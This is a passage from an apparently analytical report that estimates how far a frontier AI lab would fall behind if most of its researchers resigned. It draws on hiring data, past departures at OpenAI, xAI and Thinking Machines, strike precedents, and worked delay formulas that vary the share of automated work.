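The last two rows of the table cover the opposite case, in which outside experts stop work and the staff stay. The smaller loss assumes that staff know enough to do the experts' work. They could write programming problems, but few could grade a diagnosis. However, the lab would still have its old rubrics, reward models and task environments, which the formula leaves out, so the 51 per cent figure is probably too high for the first few months.

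Meta paused its work with Mercor, a supplier of contractors, after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子. Meta could still use other suppliers. To cut a lab off, contractors would have to stop working at several suppliers at once. That would be hard to coordinate because they are scattered across countries, work from home and often don't know who else is on a project.

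A lab can also add contractors quickly when the skills are common. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task while the project's workforce tripled. Rare specialists have more bargaining power. Foody says labs want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, although he gains from making experts sound scarce.

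In an industry-wide stoppage, any one lab would probably lose little ground to its competitors, since they buy from many of the same companies. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it now hopes to add Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

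## How fast departed researchers can be replaced

Outside experts can do little of what a lab's own staff do, so a lab that lost nine-tenths of its researchers and engineers would have to hire replacements. The speed of hiring matters as much as the initial loss, because the lab falls further behind until the positions are filled.

When a researcher leaves, the lab gets less done until the replacement is as useful as the person who left. The lab first has to find a candidate, persuade them to join, wait until they are free to start, decide which secrets they may see, and teach them how the lab works. Labs publish almost nothing about how long these steps take.

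### From vacancy to useful work

Finding candidates is probably the quickest step, since the leading labs hire from the same small group of researchers, as Axios notes, and managers already know many of them. Waiting for them to start can take much longer. Fortune (2025) reports that Google DeepMind has used non-compete clauses that bar departing staff from working for a rival for 6 to 12 months. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce such clauses, so a researcher there can move within weeks. Candidates abroad may need a visa. The United States allots most new H-1B visas, its main work visa for engineers, once a year, so a badly timed offer could delay the start by many months.

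The lab then has to decide how much access to give each new hire. Someone who wants to steal its model weights or training code could easily get in among hundreds of people hired at once. Vetting them all carefully would reduce that risk but slow the recovery. Recruiting from competitors can also lead to lawsuits. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, which now employs more than 400 former Apple staff, for allegedly using Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of candidates.

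A lab could lose nearly as much work while new researchers learn the job as it loses while posts are empty. Suppose a lab fills 900 vacancies evenly over eight months, and each newcomer's productivity rises steadily from zero to full over six months. The average post is empty for four months, so the lab loses 3,600 person-months of work to vacancies. Each newcomer also loses the equivalent of three months while learning, or another 2,700 person-months in total. The six-month figure is invented, because no lab seems to have published one.

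### How many candidates there are

In August 2026, Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies (Nolan 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Nine hundred vacancies would be only about 4 per cent of that. But many of these people have probably never worked on a frontier model, and the count leaves out academics and everyone at other companies. There seems to be no good estimate of how many people could do frontier research.

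A mass resignation would also put 900 experienced researchers on the job market. If rivals hired them, the rivals would need fewer other candidates, some of whom might join the depleted lab instead. The total supply of researchers would shrink only if those who resigned gave up AI research, which is more likely if they left because they feared AI.

Labs replace people all the time, but far more slowly than they would have to after a mass resignation. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports data from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) showing that 80 per cent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. OpenAI's figure implies that about 18 per cent of a group of recruits leave each year. At that rate, nine-tenths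 of them would take more than 11 years to leave.

Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60 per cent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. DeepMind still hired about two people for each one it lost. Nolan reports that 19.2 per cent of the leavers specialised in language and multimodal models, compared with 15.6 per cent of the joiners, and calls this a net loss. But because DeepMind hired so many more people than it lost, the number of such specialists would still have risen. A lab that had to replace nearly everyone could easily hire enough people overall but too few who understood one essential part of the work.

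### What money can buy

Leading labs could afford to pay replacements. OpenAI's British company had an average of 110 employees in 2025, who cost £2.3 million each on average, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). At that rate, 900 people would cost about £2.1 billion a year. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to figures from its share prospectus (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

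A mass resignation would make a lab's shares less attractive to recruits. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary makes up 40 per cent of total pay at AI labs. If the rest is shares, and investors halve the company's valuation when its researchers leave, an offer loses 30 per cent of its value. Fortune (2026) notes that researchers may consider share options in young labs riskier than those at OpenAI or Anthropic. An established lab left with a tenth of its staff might face the same doubts, although it could offer more cash to compensate.

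Meta's 2025 hiring campaign shows how much recruiting a lab can do by offering very high pay. To staff a new unit called Superintelligence Labs, Meta offered pay packages that reached hundreds of millions of dollars at the top end. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg often made offers personally to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*. In August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had frozen hiring in its AI division after recruiting more than 50 researchers and engineers.

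At Meta's rate of 50 hires every three months, a lab would take four and a half years to fill 900 vacancies. But Meta was pursuing a small elite and chose to stop, so a lab willing to hire good researchers who aren't famous could go much faster.

Money was less effective at keeping people than at hiring them. Axios reports that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Meta still gained two engineers for each one who left over the year to August 2025, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. He said his employees were staying anyway.

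Top researchers told Axios that they also care about access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. A lab that had just lost nine-tenths of its staff could offer plenty of all three. Each researcher would have ten times as much computing power as before, and most senior posts would be vacant.

### How fast labs have grown

The leading labs have hired very quickly in recent years. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the growth of OpenAI's staff since late 2022 at 0.85 log points a year, or a factor of e^0.85 = 2.34. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.86 for frontier labs, with a range of 0.64 to 1.15.

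Other counts give different growth rates. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* finds that headcount grew 2-fold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at DeepMind. Using Epoch AI's data, it finds 1.7-fold for OpenAI and 3-fold for Anthropic. Epoch AI warns that a reported headcount may already be months old. Anthropic's prospectus is more reliable. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* cites it for a headcount of about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, which is 2.7-fold growth a year.

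Most of these figures include salespeople and other staff who do no research. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up only 12 per cent of Anthropic's open roles in March 2026 and 7 per cent of OpenAI's. Sales and related work made up 31 per cent at Anthropic and 28 per cent at OpenAI.

How fast OpenAI could replace departed researchers depends on what share of its hires are researchers. In March it planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026*. Vedomosti's *OpenAI планирует почти удвоить штат сотрудников до конца года* (2026) reported that it expected to hire about 12 people a day. If all of them were researchers, OpenAI could fill 900 vacancies in 75 days. If only 7 per cent were, it would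 need almost three years. The longer figure is too pessimistic, since many of the vacancies would be for engineers. Job advertisements are also an imprecise guide to hiring, because one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none.

### Eight months or 2.7 years

Two simple assumptions give a fast and a slow recovery for a lab of 1,000 people that has lost 900. Both use growth of 0.85 log points a year.

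In the fast case, the lab still manages all the hiring it had planned. It would have added 1,340 people over the coming year, so if it spreads them evenly, it replaces the 900 in about eight months:

T = 0.9 ÷ (e^0.85 − 1) = 0.67 years

In the slow case, the lab can only grow in proportion to the people it has, so the remaining 100 become 234 after a year and 548 after two:

T = ln(10) ÷ 0.85 = 2.7 years

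Even the fast case assumes that hiring would have kept accelerating. If the lab kept hiring at its rate on the day the staff left, 850 a year, replacing them would take about 13 months. But these growth figures leave out people hired to replace ordinary leavers. Nolan reports that OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left in 2025, so it hired about a fifth more people than it grew by. Hiring at that higher rate would shorten the 13 months to 10 or 11, if none of the new people left.

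The next table repeats the two calculations with Zeki's growth rates for research and engineering staff alone.

| Growth rate used | Staff multiply each year by | Fast recovery | Slow recovery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, all staff (Ho and Whitfill) | 2.34 | 8 months | 2.7 years |
| Anthropic, research and engineering (Zeki) | 2.52 | 7 months | 2.5 years |
| OpenAI, research and engineering (Zeki) | 1.97 | 11 months | 3.4 years |
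| Google DeepMind, research and engineering (Zeki) | 1.27 | 40 months | 9.6 years |

DeepMind's figures are surely too high. It loses more people than the other two, so much of its hiring doesn't show up as growth, and it could recruit faster in an emergency. But the last row shows that a lab that is no longer growing quickly may lack the recruiters and routines for rapid hiring.

The slow recovery lasts four times as long as the fast one, but the lab loses more than five times as much work because most of the new people arrive near the end. Before allowing for training, the lab loses about 19,800 person-months in the slow case and 3,600 in the fast one.

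Once the lab gets back to 1,000 people, it still has far fewer than the 10,000 it would have had after 2.7 years of uninterrupted growth. But its old headcount should bring back roughly its old pace, because the easier ideas it missed during the gap would still be there to find.

### Who would train the newcomers

Which recovery is more realistic depends on who does the hiring and training. Recruiters might stay, since they don't do research, and if they left too, the lab could pay search firms to find candidates. But nine-tenths of the researchers and engineers, who do the technical interviews and train new hires, would have left.

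Hiring and training replacements could soon leave the remaining researchers no time for research. Suppose, using invented but reasonable figures, that each hire takes 30 hours of interviews, including those with rejected candidates, and that each newcomer needs five hours a week of a colleague's time for six months. To hire at the fast rate of 112 people a month, the 100 who stayed would spend about a fifth of their time on interviews. After six months, teaching about 670 newcomers would take another 84 per cent. Together, these tasks would take slightly more than all their working hours.

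The early newcomers could help teach the later ones, but only what they had already learned. So the slow calculation probably fits better for the first months, and the fast one once a few hundred newcomers can work without help.

Small labs have also grown faster than 0.85 log points a year. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that in one year Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. At Anthropic's rate, a lab would grow tenfold in 1.8 years. A recovery of one to two years therefore seems more likely than eight months or 2.7 years, provided the lab can still pay and people still want to work there.

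### If the staff left on principle

People might not want to join the lab if its staff had left because they thought its research was too dangerous. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep top researchers. More than 1,200 lab employees signed July's letter about pacing AI, though signing it doesn't show that they would turn down a job offer worth several million dollars.

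If half of the suitable candidates refused, and the lab therefore hired at half the rate, the fast recovery would take 16 months and the slow one 5.4 years. But refusals would slow the recovery much less if the lab had too few people to train newcomers, because it couldn't take on every candidate anyway.

Replacements might be less loyal than the researchers who left. A source told Axios that Amodei has worried about recruits who come to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. Such recruits could leave as soon as a rival offered more.

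The lab could fill the posts fastest by rehiring the people who had left. They already know the code, so an agreement could close most of the gap within days. In return, they might demand a pause in training, an outside auditor or new leadership. Individual researchers sometimes return to labs they have left, but a whole staff would have much more bargaining power.

A company could try to win leavers back by offering to restore the unvested equity that employees normally forfeit when they resign. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's outstanding share options were worth $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June, including about $48 billion in options that holders could not yet exercise. The other $50 billion would help leavers hold out, though not immediately, because Anthropic's listing plans limit how soon staff can sell their shares. The longer the dispute lasted, the more leavers would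 find other jobs.

### What strikes suggest

In August 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, most of the workforce. Supervisors, non-striking controllers and military staff initially kept about half of the flights running. The government expected to restore normal staffing within two years, but it took closer to ten. This is perhaps the closest precedent for losing most of a skilled workforce at once, and it suggests that recovery is slow.

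Work can also continue at a lower quality. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner found that patients admitted during nurses' strikes in New York State were about 18 per cent more likely to die in hospital. Hospitals that hired replacement nurses did no better than those that didn't. Replacements at an AI lab might have even more trouble, because each lab has its own methods, whereas nurses have standard training. However, unlike a hospital facing an emergency, a lab can postpone a training run until somebody understands it.

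A partial return could also cause problems. Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas found that tyres made at a Firestone factory in Illinois during a labour dispute in the 1990s were more likely to fail. Defects were especially common when replacements and returning strikers worked side by side. If half of a lab's former staff came back to work alongside their friends' replacements, the two groups might also work together badly.

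### Agents as teachers

AI agents might shorten the training of newcomers, but no lab seems to have published a measurement. The closest evidence comes from a call centre, where Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that support workers with an AI assistant performed as well after two months in the job as those without one did after more than six.

If agents shortened a lab's training from six months to two, the lab would lose 900 person-months to training instead of 2,700. In the fast recovery, the total loss would fall from 6,300 to 4,500. Agents could help even more by saving the remaining staff's time. A newcomer who can ask an agent why her experiment crashed doesn't need to interrupt one of the few people who know the system. But problems repeat less often in research than in call centres, where an assistant can learn the best answers to recurring problems from past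 conversations.

Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions in September. These figures don't measure how quickly people learn, because a new engineer with Claude's help might submit as much code in her first week, long before she could judge which code was worth writing.

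## Departures at technology companies and what followed

The closest a leading AI lab has come to a mass resignation was a threat by OpenAI's staff in November 2023, which lasted less than two days. On 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that Altman would lead a new research team there and offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow. By the evening of 20 November, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Late the next day, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

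More than 90 per cent of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign, about the same share as in this report's worked examples. The threat led the board to reverse its decision within days. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that three board members who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence lost their seats. Because almost nobody left, the episode shows only how much the company feared losing its staff, not how much their departure would have slowed its research.

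The OpenAI employees' threat to leave for Microsoft was also unusually strong. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and held a licence to its technology, so employees who moved there could probably have continued working with much the same models and chips. People who left another lab would normally have to start again without either. OpenAI also could not have replaced its employees with AI agents, which did almost none of the research in 2023.

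### The people who founded Anthropic

A smaller group had already left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. WSFL-TV's *AI safety shake-up* notes that they cited concerns about how OpenAI was governed. At least seven people left at first, and several colleagues soon followed. OpenAI had well over 100 employees, so the group was probably at most about a tenth of the staff, but it included the head of research, Dario Amodei, and the first author of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time.

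OpenAI released GPT-4, its next flagship language model, in March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3. The gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3 had been only 15 months. The departures may have contributed to the longer wait, but GPT-4 also needed far more computing power, and OpenAI spent about six months testing it before release. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the company also released Codex, which writes code, and ChatGPT. The release dates are therefore not enough to determine how much, if at all, losing these researchers slowed OpenAI.

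Anthropic released its first model, Claude, a little over two years after its founders left OpenAI, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Claude was weaker than GPT-4, but Anthropic has since become one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Competition from Anthropic may therefore have hurt OpenAI more than losing its founders' work did.

### OpenAI's departures in 2024

In May 2024 OpenAI lost Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who together led a team working on the control of future AI. Co-founder John Schulman left in August. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained, and that the others had given up individually, without coordinating. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left in September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Nova empresa da 'mãe do ChatGPT' lança primeiro modelo de IA; conheça* reports that Murati had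 briefly replaced Altman in 2023 and was among those who pressed for his return.

OpenAI did not visibly slow down afterwards. It released its first reasoning models that autumn and, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, shipped over 20 model updates in the year to February 2026. But its workforce roughly doubled between the 2023 letter and the end of 2024, so it was gaining people much faster than it lost them. In addition, most of the leavers Kokotajlo counted worked on safety rather than on making models more capable. The two kinds of work overlap, though. Goldman points out that AGI safety researchers developed some of the most effective ways of controlling today's chatbots.

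Anthropic had a smaller loss in February 2026, when Mrinank Sharma, the head of its safeguards research, resigned. METR found that Anthropic's capability scores rose faster than before during a period that includes his departure, but nobody would expect one safety researcher's resignation to noticeably affect those scores.

### xAI loses all its founders

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost a much larger part of its leadership. Musk recruited 11 co-founders in 2023, and all of them had reportedly left by 28 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). They included the chief engineer and the heads of the reasoning team and of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Most of them left within about three months.

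The Information reports that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on xAI's Grok models also left after SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February. Some resigned and others were dismissed. Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines hired some of them. Fortune (2026) reports that one early co-founder joined OpenAI, another started a venture capital firm, and a third left for health reasons. There is no published count of xAI's researchers, so the share who left is unknown.

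At least one project seems to have stopped because of a departure. xAI reportedly paused Macrohard, an attempt to build an agent that could do any office job, when its leader left weeks after taking charge (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). The company still had one of the world's largest training clusters, with more than 200,000 chips. In August, Musk reportedly told a meeting of employees from Cursor, a maker of coding tools, that xAI had "fallen behind" (Pearl, 2026, *Not ‘Used to Losing’*). SpaceX had just bought Cursor for $60 billion to catch up.

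This fits the view that a lab needs experienced researchers however many chips it has, but xAI was in trouble before most of the departures. Co-founder Jimmy Ba reportedly resigned amid tensions over demands to improve the models, and Musk said in March that the company's coding tools couldn't compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Poor results may have driven people out, and their leaving may then have made the results worse. Musk has described some of the exits as part of a planned reorganisation.

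Buying a company of engineers also made it harder to tell how much harm the departures had done. SpaceX's AI group has itself laid off around 60 people, most of the team behind Grok's image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Layoffs let a company close a less important project and protect the rest, but a lab can't choose who resigns. It could still move the remaining staff to its most important work.

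### Thinking Machines replaces its leavers

Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. In January 2026 it lost two co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, and an early researcher, Sam Schoenholz, to OpenAI, where all three had worked before. A former OpenAI researcher who knew people at the start-up attributed the departures mostly to money, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). By April, Meta had hired seven members of the founding team, including Joshua Gross, who had led the launch of the lab's main product, according to Infobae's *El último movimiento de Meta en la carrera de la IA* (2026). OpenAI had by then hired a fourth person from the lab.

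These 11 people were probably about a third of the original team. NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab* reports that the company had more than quadrupled in size since its launch, to around 130 employees, so it must have started with 32 or fewer.

Thinking Machines nevertheless released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July. *Inkling* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes a model trained from scratch with 975 billion parameters. According to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026), the company said that Inkling was not the strongest model available. It offered the model as a base that other firms could adapt.

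Losing a third of its founding team therefore didn't stop the lab from training a large model. It had hired far more people than it lost, reaching roughly 200 employees by July, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. It also used a published model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI to generate some of its early training data, and a lab that lost its staff could do the same. Nobody can tell whether Inkling would have come sooner or been better if those founders had stayed, because the lab had released no earlier model to compare it with.

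### Twitter kept running

Twitter is the best-known company to lose most of its staff and keep operating. Musk bought it in October 2022, and roughly 80 per cent of the workforce had gone within months, according to The Next Web. Musk later said that staff had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. He dismissed about half of them at once, and many others left when he demanded a commitment to long hours. The site stayed online, although some commentators had expected it to collapse.

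Twitter became less reliable for a time. NetBlocks, an internet monitor, counted at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022. In March an internal change broke links and images across the site. Twitter still added features such as longer posts for subscribers, so the remaining engineers could do more than maintain the existing software.

An AI lab's equivalent of keeping Twitter online is answering customers' questions with a model it has already trained. The software exists, much of the work is routine, and engineers can see at once when something breaks. A lab that had lost 90 per cent of its staff could probably do this too, perhaps with more outages. Improving a frontier model is harder than running one, and much harder than adding longer posts to a website, because it depends on finding methods that nobody has tried, and a bad choice may not become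 apparent for months.

Twitter's management also chose many of the cuts, and Musk could bring in engineers from his other companies. Twitter's experience is therefore good evidence that a lab's products would survive a mass resignation, but very weak evidence about the pace of the lab's research.

### Models already on the way

The table lists the next notable model released after each of five departures. A release soon after a departure shows little about how much the departure slowed the lab, because the people who left may have done most of the work on that model.

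| Departure | Next notable model | Time between them |
|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI, December 2020 | DALL·E, January 2021 | 1 week |
| Sutskever and Leike leave OpenAI, May 2024 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 4 months |
| Murati leaves OpenAI, September 2024 | Full version of o1, December 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz leave Thinking Machines, January 2026 | Inkling, July 2026 | 6 months |
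| Four senior engineers and researchers leave Google, August 2026 | Gemini 4, September 2026 | Less than 2 months |

OpenAI couldn't have developed DALL·E, an image generator, in the week after Amodei left. Google's case is similar. Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, some of its most celebrated technical staff, left together to found a start-up, Discovery Loop. The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup* reports that Hassabis's memo about the changes praised progress on the unreleased Gemini 4. The flagship version of the previous Gemini was already overdue after missing a planned June launch, so the departures can't have caused that delay unless the work had suffered before the four announced they were leaving.

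People also choose when to leave. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines who had moved to Meta, put off leaving until Meta had launched its Muse models. If many researchers wait for a launch before leaving, the lab will release little in the months after they go, even if their departure barely slows its work.

Growing computing budgets also make the loss of researchers harder to notice. Suppose that a lab's algorithms normally triple in efficiency each year while its training compute grows 4.5-fold, in line with the estimates given earlier. If departures slowed algorithmic progress by 10 per cent, a model due in 12 months would arrive about two weeks late. If they halved the rate of progress, it would arrive about three months late. Labs often miss their schedules by that much for other reasons, so outsiders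 could easily overlook a serious loss of researchers.

### What rivals gain

Most of the well-known researchers in these cases joined a competitor or founded one. When that happens, the lab they leave falls behind its rivals for two reasons: it slows down, and somebody else speeds up. If *s* is a rival's new pace divided by its old one, the lab loses this many months relative to the rival over *T* months:

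relative loss = (s − r) × T

If the rival gains nothing, *s* is 1 and the formula gives the same delay as before, leaving aside the time spent relearning lost knowledge. If *s* is above 1, the lab's loss relative to the rival is larger than its absolute loss.

The table applies this to four equal labs, each with 1,000 staff and agents that do ten times as much work as the staff. One lab loses 900 people for a year, and every lab keeps its existing chips and agents. The calculation uses an automated share of 0.6, a task elasticity of 0.61 and a weight of 0.41 on cognitive labour, and does not adjust for duplicated work.

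| Where the 900 people go | Pace of the lab they left | Pace of a lab that hires them | Months lost to that rival in a year | Fall in the four labs' combined research input |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| They leave AI research | 0.46 | – | 6.4 (to any rival) | 13% |
| 300 to each of the three rivals | 0.46 | 1.08 | 7.3 | 8% |
| All to one rival | 0.46 | 1.19 | 8.7 | 9% |

The depleted lab loses more than any rival gains, because an extra researcher is worth less at a lab that already has 1,000. Rivals' gains would also start more slowly than the table shows, because newcomers have to learn how their new lab works. But rivals would learn which ideas had worked and failed at the old lab, at least as far as the leavers could lawfully tell them.

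A rival may not keep these gains for long. Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026 and had moved to Meta by August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, has also left, and Axios cites a report that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

A rival can benefit from hiring a few prominent people even if their research adds little. The former OpenAI researcher quoted by Kahn and Goldman suggested that OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, had seen a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising, because investors dislike seeing founders leave. If investors then invest less, the lab that lost its founders can buy fewer chips, and its research slows further.

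When staff resign because they think AI research is dangerous, their next job affects how much their departure slows it. In the table, the four labs together slow by 13 per cent if the leavers give up AI research, but by only 8 or 9 per cent if rivals hire them all. Sharma, who left Anthropic warning that "the world is in peril", planned to study poetry.

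## How many months of progress a resignation would cost

Release dates are too crude to show how far a lab falls behind when its staff leave, but the formulas for research and rehiring allow a rough estimate. The simple version of the delay, (1 − r) × T, assumes that the pace stays low and then recovers all at once. In practice it would rise as new people arrived, so the lab's delay is the shortfall in pace added up over the whole recovery:

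D = ∫ (1 − r(t)) dt, from the resignation until the staff are back to full strength

The delays below are new calculations, not published estimates. In each case, 900 of a lab's 1,000 researchers and engineers leave, and agents do ten times as much work as the original staff. The task elasticity σ_t is 0.61, no work is duplicated (λ = 1), and at first the automated share α stays fixed. The lab replaces the people who left either at a steady rate over eight months or in proportion to its current headcount, which takes 2.7 years. New hires are assumed to be fully productive on arrival, which is optimistic. The delays are measured against a lab that stays at 1,000 people, so a lab that would otherwise have kept growing would lose more.

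### One slow recovery, step by step

Take the slow recovery at α = 0.9, and leave out experiment compute for now, so that pace depends only on cognitive labour.

| Months since the resignation | Staff | Pace (r) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 0.62 |
| 8.1 | 178 | 0.74 |
| 16.3 | 316 | 0.84 |
| 24.4 | 562 | 0.93 |
| 32.5 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

In the first 8.1 months the pace averages 0.68 of normal, so the lab loses 0.32 × 8.1, or 2.6 months of progress. It loses another 1.7, 0.9 and 0.3 months in the next three periods, for a total of 5.5 months. Almost half of the loss comes in the first quarter of the recovery. If the lab could rehire at the fast rate, it would lose only about 25 days in total.

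### The delay at each level of automation

The next table shows the months lost for other values of α, using the same calculation. The last two columns also include experiment compute, using a Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of 0.41 on cognitive labour.

| Automated share (α) | Fast rehiring, thinking only | Slow rehiring, thinking only | Fast rehiring, with compute | Slow rehiring, with compute |
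|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 18.4 | 1.7 | 10.3 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 hardly shortens the delay, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 removes about four-fifths of it. Raising α above 0.95 shortens the delay only a little more.

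Including experiment compute in the calculation roughly halves the estimated delays. But if σ_c is near zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate, the delays calculated from thinking alone still apply to a lab that had no spare thinking capacity before the resignation.

The weight of 0.41 on cognitive labour may also be too low. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that their progress would be 40 per cent slower with a tenth of the compute. That gives compute an exponent of 0.22 in the Cobb-Douglas formula. If no work is duplicated, 0.78 remains for cognitive labour, and the lab loses 15 months of progress instead of 9.4 in the slow recovery at α = 0.6. But Davidson and Houlden assume a good deal of duplication (λ = 0.6), which leaves only 0.38 for cognitive labour, close to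 the 0.41 used here.

Their own central values are lower still, and imply that pace is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power of 0.3. A lab without agents would then keep half its pace after losing 90 per cent of its staff. Such guesses should be consistent with what people expect from automation. Greenblatt and Lifland argue in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that anyone who expects much less progress from a lab with fewer researchers and less time should also expect much more from a lab with many automated researchers.

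For a lab like Anthropic today, with α near 0.6, recovery seemed most likely to take one to two years. The lab would lose 2.3 months of progress if it hired steadily over one year, and 7 months if its staff grew proportionally over two years.

### A halt, relearning and nobody to hire

The formula assumes that research continues at a lower pace immediately after the resignation. A real lab might stop most of it for a few weeks while it cancelled 900 people's access, checked that none of them had copied the model weights, and found out which jobs were running and who could still manage them. There seems to be no evidence on how long this would take, so three weeks is only an assumption.

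A halt delays a highly automated lab more than one that relies on people. At α = 0.5, with compute included, the depleted lab would have been working at 0.43 of its old pace, so a three-week halt adds only nine days to its delay. At α = 0.99, it would have been working at 0.97 of its old pace, so the halt adds 20 days, five times what it loses over the whole fast recovery. Such a lab could avoid most of this loss by planning in advance how its agents should continue while people secure the systems.

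Relearning what the leavers knew adds another *M* months, two in the earlier example, unless agents can recover the missing knowledge cheaply.

If the lab never rehired and α stayed at 0.6, it would lose 6.4 months of progress every year. At 0.9 it would lose 2.1 months a year, and at 0.99 about 12 days. Without rehiring or further automation, these losses would continue indefinitely, so the delay would have no fixed total.

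### If automation continues during the gap

α is unlikely to stay fixed for 2.7 years. If agents keep taking over tasks, the lab may automate its way out of the shortage before it can hire its way out. But it would do so more slowly than a fully staffed lab, because fewer people would be improving the agents.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* provides the numbers for a rough simulation. In its central estimates, the share of tasks that only humans can do falls by 60 per cent every 131 days. It attributes 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more training compute. After a resignation, growth from algorithms should slow along with the lab's research, while growth from compute could continue if the remaining engineers managed to run larger training jobs.

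If the lab starts at α = 0.6, it would reach 0.89 after six months and 0.97 after a year with its full staff. With a tenth of its staff and slow rehiring, it would reach 0.86 and 0.96 at the same points. The resignation barely slows automation, mainly because more than half of the growth doesn't depend on the lab's own algorithms.

| Rehiring | Months lost, α stays at 0.6 | Months lost, α keeps rising |
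|---|---:|---:|
| Fast (8 months) | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Slow (2.7 years) | 9.4 | 3.2 |
| None, after two years | 12.9 | 3.9 |

If α rises on trend, even a lab that never replaces anybody loses only about four months of progress over two years, mostly in the first eight months, because better agents arrive before most of the new staff would have. Including the assumed three-week halt and two months of relearning, the total loss is about three and a half months with fast rehiring and five and a half with slow rehiring.

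These results depend on a trend that may not hold after a mass resignation. If the remaining engineers could not use extra training compute, so that all growth in the time horizon slowed with the lab's pace, the delay under the slow recovery would be 3.8 months instead of 3.2. If each doubling of the time horizon automated only 30 per cent of the remaining work, the low end of the paper's range, the delay would be about 5.5 months.

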